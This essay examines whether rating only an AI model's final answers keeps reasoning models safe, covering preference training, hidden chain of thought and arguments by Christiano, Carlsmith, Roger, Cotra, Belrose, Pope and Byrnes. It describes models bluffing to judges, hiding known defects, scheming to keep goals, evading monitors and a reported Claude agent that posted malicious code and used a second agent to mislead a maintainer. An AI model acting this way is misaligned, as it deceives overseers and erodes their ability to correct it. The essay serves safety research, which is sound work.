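# Does judging only an AI model's final outputs still protect us when it thinks at length first?

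## What is judged, and what happens before the answer?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that developers first train to predict text. Prediction alone does not make the model a helpful or safe assistant, so developers train it further. A judge rates the model's finished answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards answers that rate well. The judge may be a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or an automatic test. Output-level preference training uses ratings or comparisons of finished answers and does not rate how the model reached them.

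When this method came into wide use in 2022, chatbots did little before answering a request. Current models may first write thousands of words of reasoning, search the web and run programs. The judge often sees none of this deliberation. It is an open question how far rating only the answer still keeps such a model safe.

### One token at a time

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. In each run, called a forward pass, the model converts the text into long lists of numbers and processes them through a fixed stack of layers. The numbers computed inside the layers are called activations, and they never appear as text.

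Because the stack is fixed, one forward pass can do only so much work. Writing down an intermediate result lets later passes build on it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for the Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model notes that dividing 1071 by 462 leaves 147, that dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and that 21 divides 147 exactly. Each division after the first uses a remainder already in the text. The model then answers 21.

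The text a model writes before its answer is called written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Unwritten reasoning is computation that stays in the model's activations. Some of it helps produce every token, including the tokens of the written reasoning.

### Preference training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers started with GPT-3, which could continue internet text but followed instructions poorly. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

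Comparisons came next. For each of some 33,000 prompts, the researchers showed a contractor between four and nine answers to rank. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. To these pairs the researchers fitted a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it gives a single number instead of a next token. Write q for the request, o for the output and r(q, o) for that number. Fitting the reward model means making the following quantity as small as possible, on average over the pairs:

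−log σ( r(q, o⁺) − r(q, o⁻) )

Here o⁺ is the answer the contractor preferred, o⁻ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 1 means a predicted 73% chance that a contractor will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 means a 95% chance.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and the algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty, which grew as the model moved away from its starting point in this stage, limited the changes. Each episode consisted of one prompt, one answer and one score.

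Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to those of GPT-3. But the judgments were imprecise. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data about 70% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not measure honesty, because that would mean comparing what the model wrote with what it "believed", and they could not infer its beliefs. They measured whether its statements were true instead.

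Later methods changed how models are trained more than what is judged. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that direct preference optimisation drops the reward model and trains directly on the pairs of compared answers. Constitutional AI replaces many of the human comparisons by having the model criticise and revise its own outputs against a list of written principles. Both methods still compare or correct the finished answer.

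### Reasoning models

InstructGPT wrote only an answer, so a reward on the answer covered all of its text. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write long reasoning before they answer, so a reward on the answer covers only part of what these models write.

Before reasoning models, people got ordinary chatbots to do some reasoning by adding "think step by step" to a request. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes two ways reasoning models differ. First, their chain of thought is private and training does not penalize what they write there, whereas a chatbot's step-by-step text was part of its reply and had to be as helpful and harmless as the rest. Second, their training in effect searches for whatever reasoning is most useful for reaching a high-reward answer.

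Many of these rewards come from tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. OpenAI's *chain of thought monitoring* describes training environments in which the model receives a partly written code repository and an instruction to make it pass all the unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code does what it should. The model then alternates between reasoning and actions such as viewing or editing files. Developers commonly use preference training on the same models too, so several judges may score the same model.

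Let c stand for the written reasoning, together with any tool calls and their results. The output o is whatever the model hands over at the end, whether a message or a set of changed files. A model π first produces c from the request and then o from both:

π(c, o | q) = π(c | q) × π(o | q, c)

Training raises the average reward r(q, o), which does not depend on the reasoning c. Two attempts that end in the same output therefore earn the same reward, however different their reasoning. Training still affects the reasoning, because when an attempt scores well, the algorithm makes its reasoning tokens more likely along with its output tokens.

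Developers sometimes depart from this scheme by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes several such lapses. In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training its Claude Mythos model. The same error affected two other Claude models and went unnoticed for a long time. In such cases, the reward could depend on c. When developers deliberately give feedback on the steps of a model's work, this is called process supervision.

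### One coding request, from prompt to answer

OpenAI's developer documentation for reasoning models uses a simple coding request as a running example. The user wants a bash script (a short program) that reads a matrix in the form [1,2],[3,4],[5,6] and prints its transpose, with rows turned into columns, in the same format. The correct result for this matrix is [1,3,5],[2,4,6]. The table traces an imagined training run on this request, with an automatic test as the judge.

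| Stage | What happens | Symbol | Does the judge see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's instruction arrives | q | Yes, or the test's author did |
| Unwritten reasoning | Forward passes produce each token that follows | none | No |
| Written reasoning | The model works out the expected result and drafts a script | c | No |
| Tool use | The model runs the draft, gets an error message and corrects a line | c | No |
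| More written reasoning | The model notes that a space after a comma would break the script, and leaves it | c | No |
| Output | The model hands over the script | o | Yes |
| Reward | The test runs the script on a few matrices without spaces, and all pass | r(q, o) | The judge assigns it |

Suppose that in a second run the model never notices the problem with spaces and submits an identical script. Both runs earn the same reward, although in the first the model noticed the defect and didn't disclose it. A careful human judge might find the defect by reading the script, but couldn't tell from the script alone which run produced it.

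A real log shows the same gap in a harmless form. *Thinking Mode*, documentation from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, includes a demonstration in which a user asks for the next day's weather in Hangzhou. The model reasons that it needs the date, calls a date tool, reasons again, calls a weather tool, and then forecasts cloudy weather at 7 to 13°C. The user next asks about Guangzhou, about a thousand kilometres away. The weather tool is a dummy that returns the same text for every city. The model's reasoning mentions that the two results are the same, but its answer gives only the Guangzhou forecast and advice to take a light jacket. A judge who saw only the question and the answer would have no reason to doubt the forecast.

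### Three senses of "hidden"

People who call a model's reasoning hidden can mean three different things, and each calls for a different remedy.

The reasoning may exist as text that nobody shows to the judge or the user. The software developer Armin Ronacher points out on his blog that this reasoning is ordinary text. In the format of gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, one marker opens the analysis, another opens the final answer, and the model writes both in the same way. Software can cut the analysis out or leave it in, and a company can decide separately whether to show it to the judge and whether to show it to the user. For example, it can run its monitoring systems on text that customers never see, or show customers text that played no part in the reward.

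The reasoning may also be available but too long to check. OpenAI says the reasoning for one response can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. At the usual estimate of three words to four tokens, 20,000 tokens is 15,000 words, which takes about an hour to read. Some of InstructGPT's contractors ranked nine short responses to a single prompt. If each response came with 20,000 tokens of reasoning, ranking nine would take a contractor more than a working day. Developers can have another model read the reasoning, but then they have to trust that it does so correctly.

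The third possibility is that the reasoning never became text. Larger models do more computation for each token they write, and OpenAI's researchers note that this allows more of the reasoning to happen in the activations. Displaying the full chain of thought would not reveal that reasoning, however carefully someone read it. This also complicates the other two cases, since even a full and readable chain of thought may leave out part of what produced the answer. Researchers use "faithfulness" for how well the chain of thought matches what produced the answer, and "monitorability" for how well someone reading the model's reasoning or actions can tell what it is doing.

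### What users and outside researchers can see

The public sees at most a summary of the leading closed models' reasoning. OpenAI does not release the raw reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers can ask for a summary. Otherwise, they receive the answer and a count of the reasoning tokens, which they pay for. If they set a low limit on length, the model can use it all on reasoning, and they pay for a response with no visible text.

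By default, Anthropic returns an empty field in place of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but no setting returns the original. Requests to reproduce the reasoning in the answer may be refused. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series also provide only summaries, though customers pay for the full text. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. OpenAI describes its limits on carrying reasoning from one model or account to another as a safeguard against distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Whatever the motive, outsiders cannot check a summary against the original reasoning.

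Other developers show the model's full reasoning. DeepSeek returns the chain of thought as text alongside the answer. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which surveyed several companies' practices in March of that year, found that Qwen and Mistral also displayed raw reasoning, both in their apps and to developers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one with published parameters, can read all the text it generates.

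Access to Claude's reasoning has narrowed over time. According to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models that followed returned a summary. The newest models return neither by default.

This limits what independent researchers can study. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) required access to the reasoning text, so it tested two Qwen models and DeepSeek-R1 and left out closed models, whose reasoning is not public. Even OpenAI's team faced this problem in December 2025 when comparing its models with those of other companies. It used Kimi K2 Thinking, a small DeepSeek model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already replaced with newer models, because their full reasoning text was available. Evidence about the raw reasoning of the strongest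 closed models therefore comes mostly from the companies that build them, or from evaluators to whom those companies give access.

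## Why was judging only outputs thought to be safe?

Between 2014 and early 2024, before developers released reasoning models, AI safety researchers gave several reasons to think that a judge could keep a model safe without seeing how it reached its answers. Some were proposing ways to build AI. Others were estimating the risk of a disaster and treated their argument as one consideration among many. Each argument depends on a premise about deliberation, which the researchers didn't always state.

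### Harm has to pass through an output

A language model can affect the world only through its outputs, such as messages, files or commands to other programs. If a careful judge would approve of every output, what happened inside the model may not seem to matter.

In December 2014, Paul Christiano, who later helped develop preference training, proposed an AI that chooses its actions by predicting a person's approval. In his example, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano called such an AI approval-directed, as opposed to a goal-directed AI, which picks whatever action best brings about some outcome. In chess, a goal-directed program looks for moves that win, while Arthur plays the moves Hugh would rate highest, so Hugh's ability to judge moves limits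 how well Arthur can play.

Christiano accepted that limit because he expected milder failures. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the problem from the people who could correct it. But if Hugh is apathetic and rates Arthur's actions carelessly, Arthur merely does careless work, and people soon notice. Hugh could also approve of improvements to Arthur, and of a wiser overseer to replace himself, so the overseer and the AI would become more capable together.

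Applied to a model's final outputs, the argument runs as follows:

1. A model affects the world only through its outputs.
2. A judge who takes enough time will give harmful outputs low ratings.
3. Deliberation does nothing except look for the output that the judge would rate highest.
4. So a model whose outputs rate well is safe.

Christiano was already worried about premise 3 in 2014. Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and it might choose its calculations by how well they help it do so. It would then be pursuing a goal internally, even though it looked approval-directed from the outside. It might also find and exploit actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake. Christiano proposed that Arthur choose its calculations, too, by whether Hugh would approve of running them. He conceded that Arthur could not do this for every calculation, because checking for Hugh's approval is itself a calculation.

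He treated the intelligent part as a black box, with no particular kind of model in mind. It might answer questions in plain language or learn from examples. At first he doubted that anyone could produce an approval-directed agent by trying out programs and judging only their behaviour. He later wrote that gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, could probably do it.

Christiano returned to the subject in *Low stakes alignment* (2021), which describes conditions under which a good reward function is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour matters over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Developers can then train away bad behaviour before it does anything irreversible. The condition fails if AI systems can quickly corrupt their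 own training or seize resources. A chatbot that suggests recipes would probably meet the condition, but an agent that controls a bank's payments might not.

### A short answer leaves nothing to plot for

If a judge rates an answer as soon as the model gives it, the rating can't depend on what the answer leads to next year. Researchers call a model myopic when it takes no account of anything beyond the reward for its current task. An approval-directed agent can be myopic because the judge has already weighed the likely consequences in the rating.

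In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined how training on short tasks affects a model's long-range plans. He uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training in order to gain power later. He defines an episode as the stretch of time over which training actively pushes the model to optimise. For InstructGPT, an episode was a single prompt and answer. A model might still acquire a goal that extends beyond the episode, but training works against that goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward now for a later benefit.

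Imagine a model that advises a company. It can recommend the best plan, o₁, or a slightly worse plan, o₂, which would also bring the model more computing power next year. The judge notices that the second plan is worse and scores it lower by some amount δ:

r(q, o₂) = r(q, o₁) − δ, with δ > 0

Training compares the two rewards and makes o₂ less likely. The value of the extra computing power, however large, appears nowhere in the comparison.

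This reasoning requires a judge who understands the answer well enough to spot its flaws, and a reward that ignores the answer's later effects. It also requires that no step leading up to the answer have effects that outlast the task and influence later rewards. If these conditions hold, long-range plotting earns no reward, and training tends to remove plotting that lowers reward.

Carlsmith cautioned that what developers call an episode may not be the period over which training pushes the model to optimise. He cited 2020 work by Krueger and colleagues in which very simple agents, trained by a method that looked short-sighted, could learn to optimise across episodes. Companies also have good commercial reasons to train models for long tasks such as making a lot of money over the next year. His overall estimate of a 25% chance of scheming applied to goal-directed models somewhat better than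 humans, trained with 2023 methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. He thought that training on shorter tasks might reduce the risk, and that much useful safety research might not need long-range planning.

### One forward pass has little room for a plot

Carlsmith lists two kinds of reasoning that a scheming model must do and an honest model need not. The schemer has to reason from its distant goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training, and it has to keep checking whether the moment to escape has come. He compares this checking to choosing a safe moment to commit a crime in a police state, where the police keep setting traps and control much of what you know. If the schemer also sabotages its overseers' work while it waits to escape, it needs cover stories that stay consistent.

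All of this uses computation that could have gone into the task. Carlsmith makes a rough calculation for a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If deciding to scheme takes at least ten of those steps, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation.

He weighs this against a possible advantage of scheming. Many different goals would lead a model to scheme, so training could settle on a simple one, which takes fewer parameters to represent. He estimates that this would free up no more than a millionth of the parameters, so he guesses that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer more than the simpler goal helps. But he calls the calculation hazy and says both effects could be negligible next to larger ones, such as how much space developers give a model for written reasoning. He also does not know how the calculation would apply to a model that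 could remember an earlier decision to scheme, or do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task.

A Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can take about as many steps in sequence during one forward pass as it has layers. In *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger (2023) expected the first AI systems able to do all cognitive work to have fewer than 2,000 layers, and he thought that a plan to defeat humanity would take more steps than that. For comparison, a person needs minutes to think up a complex deception, which is more than 100,000 steps if each step is the roughly one millisecond a neuron takes to fire.

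Writing raises the limit. With L layers and T tokens, a model can take up to

L × T

steps in sequence, one pass through the layers per token. At 80 layers, the size of Google DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla, 25 tokens are enough to reach 2,000 steps. Roger notes that most tokens carry little useful information. If one in ten helps, the model needs 250 tokens, or a long paragraph. But then the plan passes through text that someone can read.

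The argument so far comes to this:

1. An elaborate plot takes many steps of reasoning in sequence.
2. A single forward pass allows few steps, and those spent on plotting are lost to the task.
3. A model has no other place to reason at length out of sight.
4. So an elaborate plot must either appear in the text or cost the model performance, and training selects against poor performance.

The assumption about deliberation is in premise 3. When a model writes only its answer, "the text" in the conclusion refers to that answer, which the judge reads.

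Roger gave his hypotheses about a 20% chance of being true if such systems arrive before 2030. He thought they could be wrong if engineers found a design with more internal steps, if a few thousand steps proved sufficient after all, or if an AI that was extremely good at hacking needed no elaborate plan. He also didn't think models of this kind would be safe by default, since they would still need an oversight system able to pick out the important passages from a vast amount of text.

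### A lightly trained model still writes like a person

A language model trained only to predict human text writes what a person would be likely to write. People rarely put coded plans in their text, so Roger reasoned that such a model would not hide crucial information in what it generates. Preference training then changes the model only a little.

The KL penalty gives this idea a mathematical form. Let π₀ be the model before reinforcement learning and β the strength of the penalty. If training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from π₀, the ideal result is

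π(o | q) = π₀(o | q) × exp( r(q, o) / β ) / Z(q)

where Z(q) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It follows that no output can become more likely by a factor of more than exp((r_max − r_min)/β), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. Suppose that rewards span 5 points and β is 1. The factor is then at most about 148, and an answer that the original model would give once in a billion attempts stays rarer than once in six million. The limit depends heavily on β, which developers choose. At β = 0.1 the factor could reach e⁵⁰, which in practice is no limit.

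The argument's two main premises are therefore that the original model imitates people and that later training changes it only slightly. A further premise is that training changes the model's reasoning as little as its answers, so whatever the model writes before answering still resembles what a person would write and means what it appears to mean. If these premises hold, a good answer probably has ordinary human reasons behind it.

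Roger was considering models that had learned nearly all their knowledge and ways of reasoning from human text. He expected them to keep reasoning in English because a private language would require mechanisms built from scratch, which he thought too hard for reinforcement learning. He acknowledged that, with enough computing power, reinforcement learning might still produce a language more efficient than English and make the written reasoning unreadable. Even ordinary preference training rewards a model for hiding information in its text if that makes its answers more accurate. His suggested countermeasures included training methods too weak to teach a model a secret code, such as generating several answers and keeping the best one.

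Some researchers who worried a great deal about deception agreed with part of this. They thought deception was unlikely in a model trained only on prediction, and were more concerned about later training.

### Training reshapes whatever produced the answer

In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued from the way gradient descent works. Let J be the score that training tries to raise and θᵢ any one of the model's billions of parameters. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in that parameter would affect the score, and adjusts it accordingly:

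θᵢ ← θᵢ + η × ∂J/∂θᵢ

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The same calculation runs for every parameter that helped produce the answer, so training acts on the whole computation even though the judge saw only the final output.

Belrose and Pope argued that gradient descent would make it less likely for part of a network to secretly plan to kill people, because it could repurpose the circuitry behind such a plan to improve performance directly. They contrasted this with raising a child. Developers can inspect and modify every number in a neural network, while parents can't adjust the connections in a child's brain and have to rely on examples, rewards and punishments. Even so, most people turn out reasonably kind. Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

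People who thought judging only outputs was safe assumed that training can reach every part of the computation behind a rated answer. They also assumed that deliberating about a hidden motive takes up circuitry that could be improving the answer, so dismantling that circuitry always brings some gain. They concluded that no separate motive would survive long training unchanged.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, replied that people can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that their brains don't necessarily overwrite it. He guessed that the brain edits desires by a cruder method than gradient descent. Byrnes studies a possible future kind of AI that would learn more as a brain does, changing its own parameters as it thinks. He argued that Pope and Belrose's essay drew its evidence from language models and that we could learn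 nothing from it about such a system. He found many of the essay's optimistic claims plausible if future AI were trained much like the language models of the day, though he found the pessimists' claims plausible too. Belrose disagreed that the arguments were so limited, and held that they apply to a very wide range of AI, provided that developers align it by optimising its internals directly.

### Objections from 2019 and 2022

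In 2019, before most of these texts, Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised a more general objection, which they called deceptive alignment: a model with the wrong goal could behave well so that training wouldn't change that goal. Their argument was about any trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, rather than language models in particular.

The company adviser example shows why this is a problem when we judge only outputs. A short-sighted schemer recommends o₂, loses δ in reward and gradually disappears during training. A patient schemer waits, recommending o₁ throughout training. It loses no reward, so it gets the same ratings as an honest adviser.

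According to Carlsmith, such a model must understand that it is in training and what the training rewards, care about something beyond the episode, and conclude that behaving well now will bring it or other AIs more power later. His main reason for concern is that very many goals could lead a model to that conclusion, whereas few would make it perform well for their own sake.

One reply to Hubinger is that scheming takes extra reasoning, which training may select against. Another is that a model has no reason to hide a long-range goal before it understands that it is in training, so training can change that goal whenever the goal lowers reward. Gradient descent also works in tiny steps, so it could turn an honest model into a schemer only if each step improved the reward. Carlsmith considers this a serious difficulty for one account of how scheming could arise.

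Scheming might also fail to preserve the model's goal, because gradient descent keeps adjusting the model after it begins to scheme and may change the goal too. If every goal leads to the same good behaviour, nothing in training holds any particular goal in place. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, went further and denied that the number of possible scheming goals was evidence of anything.

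Ajeya Cotra's objection doesn't require a hidden long-term goal. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (July 2022), she imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex. Alex sees a computer screen, presses keys and works on long programming, research and business advice tasks. People reward it based on its actions and the results. Whenever Magma's staff notice deceptive or harmful behaviour, they change the training to remove it, until Alex passes every test they can devise.

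Cotra argues that Alex would know which mistakes people make when they judge. If Alex had been trained by the medieval Church, it would have received more reward for keeping quiet about the Earth's motion round the Sun than for reporting it. More careful raters would reduce the number of such cases, but Alex could still gain by exploiting whatever they overlooked. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game". Complete honesty can match the reward from this strategy only if training includes no case in which Alex could see that deception would be rewarded more. While people remain in control, the result may be little worse than flattery and cutting corners. Once many copies of Alex are doing research that people can't follow, she argues, the best way to secure high rewards may be to take control of the rewards themselves.

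Cotra thought an AI takeover was more likely than not under three assumptions: companies race to build the strongest models they can, this kind of training keeps producing more capable models, and companies take only the obvious precautions. She adopted the first and third for the sake of argument. One option she considered potentially safer was to give feedback on a model's internal computation, for example by penalizing it for taking a long time to think, on the theory that lying takes longer.

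Some people answered Cotra that honesty is an especially simple strategy, so training might settle on it even if deception got slightly more reward. She thought it dangerous to rely on training that could produce such a capable model to miss a strategy that reliably gets more reward. Another reply was that the ability to manipulate people would develop gradually, so a model would fool careless raters before it could fool careful ones, and Magma would have a warning. Cotra expected that penalties for failed attempts to take control would instead teach Alex to wait. In her *Appendices*, she still expected an eventual takeover even if developers tested for bad behaviour and trained it away, unless they changed their approach.

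By early 2024, the disagreement was partly about how future models would be trained. *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong* (2024) rejected the usual case for deceptive alignment. A commenter below it asked about general systems trained to act as agents. The reply conceded that training such systems could be a very bad idea, and more dangerous than training a language model to predict text, though not certain to end in disaster.

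The premises about deliberation, with the models that their authors had in mind, are these:

| Argument | Premise about deliberation | Source | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm has to pass through an output | Deliberation only looks for the output that the judge would rate highest | Christiano, 2014 | Unspecified future AI |
| A short answer leaves nothing to plot for | No step before the answer has consequences that outlast the task and affect later rewards | Carlsmith, 2023 | Goal-directed model with the preference training of 2023 |
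| One forward pass has little room for a plot | A model can't reason at length out of sight | Carlsmith and Roger, 2023 | Network with 1,000 layers; Transformer with fewer than 2,000 |
| A lightly trained model still writes like a person | Its reasoning stays close to human text and means what it appears to mean | Roger, 2023 | Language model with slight further training |
| Training reshapes whatever produced the answer | A hidden motive takes up circuitry that could be improving the answer | Belrose and Pope, 2023 | Language models and, for Belrose, any AI whose internals developers optimise directly |

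## Can a reward on the answer tell good reasoning from bad?

Two of the arguments from before 2024 concern how training affects the reasoning behind an answer. One is that a lightly trained model keeps reasoning much as people write. The other is that training changes everything that contributed to an answer, and so gradually removes hidden motives. In a reasoning model, both depend on how the training algorithm divides the reward between the reasoning and the answer.

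### How the reasoning gets its credit

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out the update rule for a common kind of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each request q. Attempt i is a string of tokens zᵢ, with the reasoning first and the output oᵢ after it. The algorithm compares the attempt's reward with the average for the group:

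Aᵢ = r(q, oᵢ) − average reward of the group

Researchers call Aᵢ the advantage. The algorithm then moves the model's parameters in the direction

Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(zᵢ,ₜ | q, earlier tokens)

The term ∇ log π(…) gives the direction of parameter change that makes token t more likely fastest. A positive advantage Aᵢ moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one in the opposite direction. The same Aᵢ multiplies this term for every token in the attempt, from the first word of the reasoning to the last word of the answer.

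Suppose the model makes four attempts at the request for a script that transposes a matrix. In the first, it identifies a defect, that a space after a comma would break the script, and leaves it in. In the second, it identifies the defect and fixes it. The other two scripts crash. The tests contain no spaces, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +½, +½, −½ and −½. The tokens in which the model decides to leave the defect get the same weight as the tokens in which it decides to fix it.

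Over thousands of attempts, training reinforces the kinds of reasoning that tend to lead to better-rated answers. A habit that doesn't affect the reward appears about as often in above-average attempts as in below-average ones, so the updates for and against it roughly cancel. Training therefore makes hiding a defect more common only if hiding it raises the rating, and less common only if hiding it lowers the rating.

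Belrose and Pope were therefore right that gradient descent reaches every parameter behind an answer, but the update weakens a hidden motive only if attempts that involve it score worse than attempts that don't. They expected attempts with the motive to score worse because it would take up circuitry needed for the answer, which is plausible for a network that answers at once. But a reasoning model can do the extra thinking in extra tokens, and these don't lower the reward r(q, o) unless developers penalise length or the model reaches a token limit.

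### What a KL penalty preserves

The argument about lightly trained models does better, provided that developers use a KL penalty and apply it to the reasoning as well as the output. The formula for the ideal result of training then covers the reasoning too:

π(c, o | q) = π₀(c, o | q) × exp( r(q, o) / β ) / Z(q)

As before, π₀ is the original model and β the strength of the penalty. The exponential depends only on the output. If we divide by the total probability of all the attempts that end in o, it cancels:

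π(c | q, o) = π₀(c | q, o)

Among the attempts that end in a given answer, ideal training on a reward for the answer leaves each line of reasoning with the same share it had before. This is reassuring if the original model reasons much as people write, because training wouldn't make the reasoning behind that answer any stranger. But the reward also doesn't favor good reasoning over bad. If all the scripts that pass are identical, and one in a hundred came from an attempt that hid a defect, one in a hundred will still come from such an attempt after training.

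Training changes how often the model gives each answer, which can make bad reasoning more common. Suppose a model can't solve 20% of its training problems. Honestly admitting this scores 0 on those problems, while bluffing scores 1 whenever the judge mistakenly accepts the bluff, which happens one time in four. Averaged over all the problems, bluffing then scores 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 more per problem.

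Let p₀ be the share of attempts in which the model bluffs before training and p the share afterwards, and let R_b and R_h be the average rewards for bluffing and honesty. Training maximises

p R_b + (1 − p) R_h − β [ p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ]

At the maximum the derivative with respect to p is zero, which gives

R_b − R_h = β [ ln( p/(1 − p) ) − ln( p₀/(1 − p₀) ) ]

and therefore

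p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp( (R_b − R_h)/β )

Training multiplies the odds of bluffing by the exponential of the reward gap divided by β. If bluffing starts at 1%, the results are:

| Reward gap in favour of bluffing | β | Odds multiplied by | Share of bluffing after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 148 | 60% |
| −0.05 | 0.01 | 1/148 | 0.007% |

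So judging the output can suppress a bad strategy very effectively if the judge's mistakes don't favour that strategy. If they favour it even slightly, the result depends on β. Yan and Hewitt's training objective has no KL term, which is the same as setting β to zero. In this simple model, any positive gap would then eventually raise bluffing to 100%.

The calculation describes the end point of ideal training, but real training stops earlier and can reinforce only what the model tries. Yan and Hewitt's models made eight attempts at each request, so a strategy that a model initially uses 1% of the time would appear in about 8% of the groups, while one it uses once in a billion attempts might never appear. Developers may also notice and correct the judge's mistakes.

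Other simplifications make the result understate the problem. If the model can tell which problems it can't solve, it faces a gap of 0.25 on those problems, and even at β = 0.1 bluffing on them would rise to 11%. The model may also get better at bluffing during training, which would widen the gap. And a neural network's strategies aren't independent of each other, so rewarding a bluff on one task may change what the model does on others.

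### Penalties for getting caught

To discourage bluffing, the judge could subtract 1 for each bluff it detects. Clumsy bluffing, which passes a quarter of the time, would then score 0.10 less per problem on average than honesty, but skilled bluffing, which passes nine times in ten, would score 0.16 more. At β = 0.01, ideal training would divide the odds of clumsy bluffing against honesty by about 22,000 and multiply the odds of skilled bluffing by nearly nine million.

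With this penalty, bluffing raises the model's average reward if the bluff passes more than half the time. A penalty of 9 would raise that threshold to 90%, but each improvement in concealment would then add five times as much to the average reward.

Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that a sufficiently powerful AI will end up scheming if it is trained with a "behaviorist" reward, meaning one that depends only on visible behaviour or the state of the world. A reward on the final answer is behaviorist in this sense. Such a reward can penalize only the lies that the judge catches. No judge catches everything, so an AI that breaks the rules carefully will sometimes earn more reward than one that follows them. Byrnes expects the AI to learn over time to follow the rules except when it can get away with breaking them.

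Many developers test models with fake opportunities to misbehave, and could punish a model that takes one. Byrnes doubts that this would change the model's goals, and thinks the model would instead learn to recognise traps. Similarly, a prisoner who has been punished several times for trying to escape still wants to leave, and will do so if a riot later empties the prison and opens the front door.

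Here too Byrnes is thinking mainly of brain-like AI, but he believes the argument would apply equally to language models if their competence came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. In his view, that was not yet the case in 2025. He grants that preference training has avoided the worst outcomes, partly because developers limit how far it changes the model, and that prediction training gives a model good initial habits. He argues that more reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gradually weakens those habits.

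One commenter objected that Byrnes was holding the two sides to different standards by assuming that a trained AI could exploit any flaw and that its overseers were bound to have some. The AI assistants that help the judge don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the model in training can't systematically exploit them. Similarly, in the bluffing example, a penalty fails only if the model can find a bluff that passes often enough to increase its average reward. Byrnes conceded that good assistants might keep a model from going far in this direction, but he still expected it to want to escape if it were sure it would succeed. Another commenter pointed out, and Byrnes partly agreed, that a reward based on the model's internal computation might have the same weakness, since a model could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity.

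*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that are rewarded for completing a mission and penalised when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If breaking a rule earns more reward on average, even after penalties, training can lead the agent to treat the rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what its developers want. Separate training in good behaviour may not help, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to respect the rules in only one of them. More training may also make the agent less safe by making it better at evading the monitor.

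One proposal avoids the penalty. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) let the model learn from the hacks that a monitor detects, but confine what it learns from them to a designated set of parameters, which they remove after training. In their experiments, this could remove even hacks that the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. They have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

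Christiano, who in 2014 expected an approval-directed AI to fail mildly, has become much more worried. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports on the Hinton Lectures, which Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026. There, he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned that training rewards AI for a high score rather than for helping people, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano gave the example of a safety test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, then created a second agent that posed as a user of the software and tried to persuade the maintainer that the code was reasonable. The incident shows an agent deceiving someone who stood in its way, but it doesn't show how much rewarding outputs contributed to that behavior.

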